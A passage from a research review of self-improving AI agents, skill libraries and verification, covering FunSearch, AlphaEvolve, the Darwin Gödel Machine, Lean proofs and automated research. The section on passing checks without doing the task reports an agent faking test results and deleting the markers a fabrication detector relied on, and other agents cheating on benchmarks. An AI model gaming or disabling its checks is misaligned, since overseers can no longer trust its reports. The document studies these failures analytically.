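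Shang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between single rounds are weak, so they rely on the shape of the two curves and write that 50 tasks could not produce this difference by chance. But five different scores in random order would rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time. The position of the peak is also unclear, because the paper's figures for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 31 solved tasks in round 2 and 30 in round 3, the reverse of the overall scores.

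The agent also wrote its skills from these 50 tasks. On the 25 test tasks, the gated library raised Hy3's success from 32% to 44%, a gain of 12 points compared with 26 on the main tasks. It also raised the success of four other models by 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each. The paper gives no overall score for the ungated library on these 25 tasks, so it does not show whether the decline also occurs on new tasks from the same benchmark.

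The results differed on a second benchmark of 200 short requests, each of which an agent can fulfil with a single command. The agent scored 57.5% with the three hand-written skills, 65.5% with the 179 ungated skills and 69.0% with the 37 gated ones, so even the library said to be contaminated helped considerably. Shang and colleagues suggest that contamination does less damage on short tasks, where the agent uses few skills. That is plausible, but it would limit the claim about contamination to longer tasks.

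The ungated agent may also have had too many skills to use well, even if most of them were good. In an experiment described in Li's survey, an agent chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, but only 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The performance of Shang's ungated agent declined as its library grew from 105 to 179 skills. The settings differ, since Shang's agent had every skill in its instructions at once, but overload could produce the same decline as contamination.

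A better comparison would cut the ungated library to 37 skills at random. If success recovered, size would explain much of the decline; if not, bad content would be the more likely cause. The result for the version without joint selection weakly suggests that content matters. Its 58 skills did worse than the full gate's 37 even though both libraries were fairly small, but the difference was only four tasks.

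The gate's measurements also suggest that it succeeded partly by keeping the library small. Joint selection adds a skill only if it raises the measured success rate on the 14 held-out tasks. With three runs per task, the smallest possible rise is 2.4 points. The library grew by ten skills in each of rounds 2 and 3, so measured success should have risen by at least 24 points during each round's selection. On the main tasks, success rose by six points and then four. Much of the measured gain was probably luck, as in the winner's-curse experiments described earlier. A gate that chose skills partly by luck could still help the agent by preventing overload.

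### Can deleting bad skills repair a library?

A weak gate is a bigger problem if removing a bad skill later leaves lasting damage. Shang and colleagues claim that it does, because later skills inherit the error. In one of their examples, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, led to two more skills in the next round. After the researchers deleted the original, these two remained and the agent still failed four of seven Git-related tasks.

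The researchers tested the claim on the ungated library after round 5, when success had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered 1.7 points, and deleting their descendants as well brought the total recovery to 6.7 points. Success remained 5.6 points below its peak, and they conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible".

The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. On 50 tasks, 1.7 points is less than one task and 5.6 points is fewer than three. If the peak was partly luck, deleting skills could not be expected to recover all of the lost success. Overload would also produce this result, because the agent still had 171 skills after eight were deleted.

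The definition of a descendant is also a problem. Shang and colleagues count a skill as a descendant of any skill that was in the agent's context when the agent wrote it. Without a gate, the agent had the whole library in its context, so every skill from a later round would count as a descendant of every first-round skill. Deleting all the descendants of a bad skill from round 1 would then leave only the first round's skills. The researchers must have used a narrower rule in practice, and their result depends on how well that rule identified the skills that had inherited an error. Deleting descendants could also remove good skills, so it may not always work better than deleting only the original bad skill.

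Other systems do benefit from later cleaning. According to Li's survey, AutoRefine's success rate on a travel-planning benchmark fell from 35.6% to 31.1% without its regular pruning and merging of skills. The library grew to about four and a half times the size, and the agent used far less of it. But AutoRefine normally cleans its library throughout, so this result does not show that a single clean-up can fix a library that has already gone wrong.

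The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the library after every round. Restoring the copy from round 3 would bring back the skills the agent had at its peak. It would also discard any good skills from rounds 4 and 5, though the agent could write new ones from its saved runs. Contamination could then be reversed with extra work. The developer would still have to know which copy to restore, and in this experiment the scores of the best library and the worst later one differ by only six tasks out of 50.

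## Where checking is cheap: scored programs and formal proofs

Agents have extended their own capabilities furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often score a candidate solution without human help. Many researchers see this as a sign that ease of checking determines how fast agents improve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei calls this idea the "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

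Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable. The table applies them to the invoice function from earlier, tested on its forty American invoices.

| Property | Requirement | Invoice function |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Met, since each invoice has one correct date |
| Fast | Checking a solution takes seconds | Met |
| Scalable | A computer can check many solutions at once | Met |
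| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the real quality | Not met, because no test invoice puts the day first |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them | Met, by counting the dates read correctly |

Wei is writing about training, but these properties should also help an agent whose model stays the same. The agent can make more attempts when checks are fast, and it can use a score that ranks solutions to choose which attempt to build on.

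Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. A check that takes little effort to run may therefore have taken a lot of work to build.

### Searching for programs with a score

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with a scoring program. One of its problems was to find the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid with three positions along each dimension.

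In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, so there are far too many collections to try them all. But checking a collection of 512 points is easy. For each of its 130,816 pairs of points, a computer works out the one point that would complete the line and looks for it in the collection.

The researchers wrote the scoring program and a skeleton that adds points to the set one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line. The model had to write only the function that decides which point to try next. FunSearch repeats these steps:

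1. It takes two earlier functions from a database, favouring those with high scores, and asks the model for a better version.
2. It runs the new function and scores the result.
3. It discards functions that crash, run too long or give an invalid result, and stores the rest with their scores.

FunSearch divides the functions in its database into separate groups so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a good function from one of the remaining groups.

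FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size, and the results took about a million samples from the model. Such a low success rate would ruin a skill library whose checks let bad skills through, but here it only adds computation, because the scoring program never accepts an invalid set.

The same paper has a result that looks more like a skill. FunSearch wrote a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule called "best fit". FunSearch's rule also did well on problems larger than those used in the search. However, these scores are averages over sample problems, so they can't guarantee that the rule will work on a different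 mix of items, whereas the check on a cap set covers every pair of points.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a more general successor to FunSearch from Google DeepMind. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, but AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and can use around 100 hours of computing time to check one candidate, far more than Wei's few seconds. A better generator can make a slow check practical because fewer candidates need checking.

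AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, published in 1969, needed 49. The search works with approximate numbers, so the scoring program rounds them to the nearest whole or half number to make sure a solution is exact. On a chosen set of more than 50 math problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

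Novikov and colleagues often had AlphaEvolve write a search program instead of the solution itself. Each new program started from the best solution so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains, and later ones at fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve was building tools and keeping those that worked, though only for the problem at hand. Wei compares this to overfitting, which does no harm when the aim is to solve a single problem. Overfitting does matter for an agent that has to reuse a skill on new tasks.

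In June 2026, Anthropic reported on another test that is easy to score, in which Claude must speed up the code that trains an AI model. A clock can measure the speed, but someone also has to check that the faster code still trains an equally good model.

In all these cases, people supplied the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Once a score exists, other systems can use it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

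### Agents that rewrite their own code

While AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves the agent's own harness. The DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change on a coding benchmark instead.

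The system began with a simple agent that could run commands and overwrite whole files, but could not edit part of a file. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected an agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read a log of a failed task and suggested one improvement, and the selected agent then made that change to its own code. The new agent attempted 10 benchmark tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted up to 190 more.

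The archive kept every version that could still edit code, even if its score had fallen. On SWE-bench, about half of the new agents passed this basic check. The score instead affected how often the system chose an agent for further changes. An agent that solved a share α of its tasks and already had *n* working descendants in the next generation received the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

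An agent that scores 50% and has no descendants has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that scores 20% and has none. After nine working descendants, the stronger agent's weight drops to 0.05, about the same as the weaker one's. The system therefore returns to weaker agents once it has explored the better ones.

The score dropped twice on the way to the best agent for SWE-bench, after rounds 4 and 56, before later changes raised it. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected those two steps, which led to the best agent. That agent could view part of a file, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing among them.

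Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The starting agent solved 20.0% of SWE-bench tasks and 14.0% of the tasks they used from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Always changes the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
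| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The researchers present the first version, which made almost no progress, as a test of the archive, but it also stops using the score to choose which agent to build on. With the same kind of proposals, always choosing the highest-scoring agent gained about 20 points on SWE-bench, which is good evidence that a check is valuable. The full system gained another ten points by also exploring weaker agents. The version in which the original agent wrote every change gained 19 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at improving themselves.

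These scores come from the tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Some of the 24-point gain was probably luck in the choice of the best agent. Three repeated runs on Polyglot gave similar results, but a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The suggestions for improvement also relied on ground truth. On SWE-bench, o1 was given the hidden tests for the failed task and their results, though it was told to suggest changes that would help on any project. The agents' results in new settings make it easier to judge whether they had learned something general.

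| Agent improved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
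| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench transferred well, but the one developed on Polyglot hardly helped other models on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues still cite those results as evidence that the improvements carry over. Some of the Polyglot agent's changes may have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

The starting agent's poor editor also left plenty of room for improvement. Better models have since achieved more with ordinary harnesses, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the study of agent-written tests described earlier.

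### Successors with the same kind of score

The DGM assumes that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving agents, but an agent can be good at one and not the other. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by its whole line of descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the rating from the benchmark scores of the agents it has built.

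The assumption is even less safe outside programming, since a better poet is not necessarily better at rewriting a poetry agent's code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore let the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The way they scored agents stayed fixed. (Some other systems also change the evaluator during the search.)

On the full Polyglot benchmark, this system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original DGM. It also learned to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected papers, reaching 71% accuracy on new papers, and to write scoring functions for training a simulated robot. The original DGM typically scored zero on both tasks. When the researchers adapted it to these tasks by hand, it scored 59% on the papers, which was not statistically significantly different from the new system's 71%.

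The starting score on papers was also zero, but only because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format. If half of the papers had been accepted, guessing would have scored about 50%, so the real gain was much smaller than 71 points.

*Hyperagents* presents paper review as a hard-to-verify task. Judging a paper is hard, but checking a predicted decision against the recorded one is quick. The recorded decisions meet Wei's requirements for speed and scale, though they are a noisy guide to a paper's quality because reviewers disagree. The experiment shows that an agent can improve on a noisy score, but not that it learned to write good reviews, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

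Some of what the agents learned about improving themselves carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. Agents from the earlier runs produced much better graders within 50 rounds, while the starting agent produced almost no improvement. This is the best evidence here that an agent can get better at extending itself in general. But the graders still learned from human marks, and the researchers say they have not shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

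### What a proof checker guarantees

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks. A formal proof can give a guarantee that covers every case.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions, so nobody has to trust the person or model that found the proof. Unless the kernel has a bug or an extra assumption goes unnoticed, the false acceptance rate is zero.

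The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. Someone who forgets this may prove something other than what they intended. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, since Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

The invoice function has the same weakness. An agent could formally prove that the function returns either a valid date or an error for every possible string. The proof would be correct, but the function would still parse 3 April as 4 March. The statement being proved would have to specify which country's date format applies to rule out this error, and someone would have to know that the format matters.

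A proof also lacks Wei's fifth property, because a checker accepts or rejects it without measuring how close a failed attempt came. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope for this reason in 2023. An agent can work around the problem by splitting a theorem into lemmas, which are smaller results it can prove separately, so that each accepted lemma is definite progress.

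Lemmas are also unusually safe to store in a skill library. Lean's kernel rejects false lemmas, so an agent can build on any lemma in its library without inheriting the kinds of errors found in other libraries. But a true lemma may still be useless, and thousands of useless ones would make the good ones hard to find. Lean's check doesn't show which lemmas will help with later proofs, so the agent needs another way to judge that.

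*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that change their own code while working on proofs. These agents also change their benchmark as they improve, but keep Lean fixed as the verifier.

### Skills for verifying programs

Formal tools can check software as well as mathematics. A programmer adds annotations that state what each part of a program must do, and a tool tries to prove that the program meets them. Writing these annotations takes expertise, which an agent could store as a skill.

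*VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves such skills for three verification tools (Dafny, Frama-C and VeriFast). When an attempt fails, the system first checks whether the skill caused the failure. If the task was impossible or the prover too weak, it leaves the skill unchanged. Otherwise, it groups similar failures, draws a general lesson from them, and tests a revised skill on those failures and on similar ones that it did not use to draw the lesson.

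In the last step, the system keeps a revision only if the agent then passes more tasks in a separate validation set than before, without altering the original program in any task.

The table gives the share of benchmark tasks that the agents passed, averaged over three runs. SkillOpt-Lite is the strongest of the other skill-improvement methods the researchers tested.

| Agent and tool | No skill | Human-written skill | SkillOpt-Lite | VeriSkill |
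|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Dafny | 14.0% | 7.7% | 42.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Frama-C | 56.9% | 58.2% | 65.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, VeriFast | 38.0% | 24.3% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Dafny | 17.0% | 12.3% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Frama-C | 57.5% | 59.5% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, VeriFast | 41.7% | 35.0% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

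These are some of the largest gains from self-written skills in any study so far. Human-written skills, which helped considerably in *SkillsBench*, lowered the pass rate in four of the six cases. The skill developed with Codex also improved five other models' results on Dafny by 15.3 to 43.7 points.

Jia and colleagues report that the pass rate on Dafny fell from 57.3% to 36.0% when they removed "executable validation", which here means the repeated testing and revision but not the final gate. The 21-point loss therefore measures how much testing helps an agent write a good skill, while the value of the gate remains unknown. Removing the step that decides whether the skill was at fault lowered the pass rate by 13 points, so better proposals mattered too.

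The gate is fairly weak. For Dafny, it uses 20 validation tasks. If the agent passes about half of them and the results are independent, a revision with no effect on performance will still score higher than the old skill about 44% of the time. The earlier tests should catch some of these revisions.

Adding a bad skill does less harm here than in an ordinary library, because the verification tool checks every program the agent later produces. The skill will waste attempts, but it can't make the tool accept a false proof. An agent can therefore keep skills it is unsure about if it has a reliable check when it uses them.

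The system still depends on people. It compares failed attempts with human-verified solutions to find out what a skill lacks. The researchers also had to add their own check that the agent had not changed the program or used a command that skips the proof, since either would make a task much easier to pass. But the agent writes the annotations itself for Frama-C and VeriFast, so a program whose annotations specify very little could still meet both conditions.

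### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

The release shows that some results can be much harder to check than others, even within a single field. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text; otherwise, someone has to follow the whole argument. At one manuscript a week, one person would need about 14 years to read all 722 this way. The model's output is not itself an example of self-extension, but an agent could safely add the formally proved results to a library and reuse them, as long as it treated the rest as unconfirmed.

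### Passing the check without doing the task

A search that makes thousands of attempts will find unusual solutions, and it will also find weaknesses in the check.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with the DGM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a fictional tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers asked the DGM to fix this. Their harness added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector counted that as a fabrication.

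After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to its code. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fabrications continued.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents while the agents changed their own code. Gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the detector. Hiding a check therefore helps, but the agents could still change the log that the detector relied on. In FunSearch, the model cannot make that kind of change, because it writes only the function that chooses the next point.

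Selection makes the problem worse because an agent that disables the detector gets the highest score. If each new agent has a 1% chance of disabling it, by accident or design, the chance that at least one does so in 150 rounds is about 78%. Any rule that keeps only the top scorer would then discard the agent that legitimately scored 1.67. The researchers noticed this case because they looked at the code change.

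A benchmark can also reward the wrong thing even if no one changes its code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the full benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since the auditors chose the ones that models found hard. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

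Zhang and colleagues chose this version of SWE-bench because people had filtered it to keep only solvable tasks. An agent that evolves against faulty tests can lose points for a correct solution and gain them for matching a detail that the test happens to require. A model that remembers the original solution is more likely to match those details. Both effects weaken the link between the score and the ability to write good software, so the benchmark meets Wei's low-noise condition less well than it seemed to.

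METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a related problem in June 2026 when it estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with runs that involved cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes.

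An agent deciding which skills to keep would have the same difficulty. Two skills could earn equal scores, one by doing the task and the other by exploiting the test, and only someone who examined the runs could tell them apart.

### Is cheap checking the reason for the success?

The record so far fits the verifier's law, but successes are also easier to count where a score exists. If an agent wrote itself an excellent skill for handling difficult customers, it might not show up on any benchmark.

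Wei's main evidence has the same bias. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers would then see AI succeed mainly on tasks that are easy to verify, even if it were just as good at hard-to-verify ones.

Another explanation is that models have seen enormous amounts of code and mathematics in training, so their proposals in these fields start out better. In the Blocksworld experiments described earlier, GPT-4 solved far fewer puzzles once the researchers disguised the names, even though a program could check its answers just as easily and exactly.

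A better generator seems to help in the search systems too, though not always. AlphaEvolve got better results with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. FunSearch may not have needed a stronger model because it drew a million samples and its skeleton already supplied most of the program.

Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems. In the DGM experiments, every version used the same benchmark and started from the same agent and models, but the version that ignored the score when choosing which agent to change made almost no progress. Familiarity with code can't explain that difference. Although this result comes from only a few runs, it is better evidence that checking matters than many successes in mathematics would be.

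A fuller test would separately vary the check and how familiar the task is. Researchers could invent a programming language that no model has seen, and write matching tasks in that language and in Python. In each language, some agents would receive exact verdicts while building their skills, others would receive verdicts with a known share of errors, and the rest would receive no verdicts. All agents would have the same model, number of attempts and computing budget. The researchers would then score every agent on new tasks, using exact tests that no agent had seen.

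If checking is the main limit, agents should improve in both languages when they get exact verdicts and in neither when they don't. If training data matters more, agents should improve in Python even with poor verdicts and make little progress in the invented language even with exact ones. If both matter, the experiment would show whether exact verdicts help more when the model already knows the language.

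The test would have to be larger than most studies so far. Each group would need nearly 400 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. The test would also cover only programming. To correct the bias in what gets counted, researchers would have to choose a broad set of tasks in advance, including some that only experts can judge, and publish failures as well as successes. The experts should not know which results came from agents with self-written skills.

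## Where no cheap check exists, and attempts to improve the verifier too

Suppose the company asks its invoice agent to recommend which suppliers to drop. There is no answer key, and two experienced buyers might disagree. If the company takes the advice, it may need a year to find out whether doing so saved money. A good buyer could tell straight away that the agent had ignored late deliveries, but the company would have to pay a buyer to read every report.

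Research is hard to check for the same reasons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This inconsistency makes it easy to overstate what an agent can do. If each of an agent's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can report only the acceptances.

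*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could produce work that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. These errors would leave people falsely confident that a system was safe.

### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave research problems to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. A computer could score the results in one study, but experts had to judge them in the other.

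In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator.

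The evaluator used three to five benchmarks per behaviour. On each, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 25% but the geometric mean is 20%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

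For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly carried over to automated conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results did not generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark, so the agents needed a check that was broad as well as easy to run.

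Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which made the comparison easier for the agents to win.

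The agents shared their code and results in a forum, which worked somewhat like a skill library. On sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the researchers ran each version only once. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents problems with no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission.

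The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. They had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the experts' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The contrast fits the idea that agents make progress where results are easy to check, but the studies also differ in other ways. The alignment agents could test an idea in half an hour and only had to improve on an untrained model, whereas the other agents had to satisfy reviewers for a top conference. Nobody asked whether the winning alignment methods would have made good papers. They may have been quite conventional, since 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach from earlier research.

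Generation also limited the agents writing papers, which could not produce anything better even when the verifier gave the right verdict. Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft, and in about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' main criticisms, along with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

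Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between generating and verifying research, but acknowledge that they can't establish how accurate the reviewer is. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. They also studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but the team hasn't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

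### The case for improving the verifier

If checking limits an agent, the agent could get better at checking too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that this is necessary. A test or a model judge only approximates what a person wants, and people often can't describe what they want until they see a result that lacks it. As a model gets better at satisfying the check, it also gets better at exploiting the difference between the check and what the person wants. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves.

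The team wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit. In their view, most existing verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what people want. Model judges scale well and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool but too expensive to use on everything.

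They also report a clear benefit from improving a verifier. Agents training on software tasks had found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as looking up the original fix online. The researchers filtered out tasks whose tests did not match the instructions, and monitored how the agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved without cheating rose by about half, from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the total, the overall pass rate fell from 69% to 61% even though the agents solved more tasks.

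This shows the value of a better verifier, but people designed the improvement. It also doesn't show that every fixed verifier becomes unreliable as models get stronger. A stronger model cannot make Lean accept a false proof unless Lean has a bug. The argument applies best to tasks where the check approximates a goal that nobody has fully specified.

### Verifiers that learn from outside marks

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that evolves its evaluators along with its agents. It extends the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and divides the search into periods. Within each period, one fixed evaluator scores the agents' work while rival evaluators are tested on a set of examples with known answers. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has the better record on these examples. The system then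 deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

The system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy to avoid promoting an evaluator that was merely lucky. After *S* correct and *F* incorrect judgements, the estimate is a low percentile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*). At the 5th percentile, an evaluator that was right 18 times out of 20 gets about 73%, while one that was right 85 times out of 100 gets about 78%. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because there is more evidence for it.

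Iacob and his co-authors also prove a limit on how much a replacement can hurt. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the full set of known examples, and suppose that the system's estimates of *Q* are off by at most η. If it picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

When the estimates are within three points of the truth, the new evaluator can be at most six points worse than the old one. This guarantee applies only to the kinds of work in the known examples.

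On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The published percentages fit a test set of 56 or 112 tasks, so the difference is probably four or eight tasks and could be due to chance. The benchmark's own tests also guided both searches.

The system's results on writing papers are more relevant here, because no program can score a paper. Past decisions to accept or reject papers served as the known examples for training a reviewer, which then guided the writer. When the two searches used about the same resources, a panel of four model reviewers accepted 38.8% of the system's papers and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search.

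No person read these papers, and the model reviewers disagreed about them. Of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search, one reviewer accepted 1% and another accepted 64%. The result shows that the writer got better at satisfying model reviewers, but not that it did better research. On olympiad proofs, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but this lead disappeared without the marks from the first system's own evolved grader.

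An evaluator can also develop a bias that its known examples don't reveal. Reviewers from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, so Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But this reward treats each of those earlier acceptances as a mistake, and nobody checked whether some of the papers deserved acceptance.

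A verifier can also learn what to look for and store it as skills. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as generator and verifier. The model attempts a task ten times, then compares the results. In one illustration, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft, and a third gives 120 million dollars, based on the final accounts. One verifier session investigates the disagreement and finds that the final accounts replaced the draft. Another questions what all three reports agree on and finds that the figures are in euros, not dollars. A third uses both findings to choose and correct a report.

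The second session matters because agreement among attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

VeriHarness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score on five benchmarks from 49.6 to 53.7 by choosing among the ten attempts, and to 56.1 by also correcting the chosen one, without any reference answers at the time of use. A perfect selector would have reached 63.1, so selection alone achieved about 30% of the gain possible from choosing among the attempts. A verifier with the same tools but without the special procedure and skills achieved about half as much.

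People had written the checking skills used in these results, but in a further experiment the model wrote its own. It read its failures on a set of development tasks, along with the benchmark grader's verdict on each part of the work, and proposed new skill libraries. The system adopted the library with the highest development score if that score at least matched the current library's. The researchers then tested the final library on tasks not used in this process.

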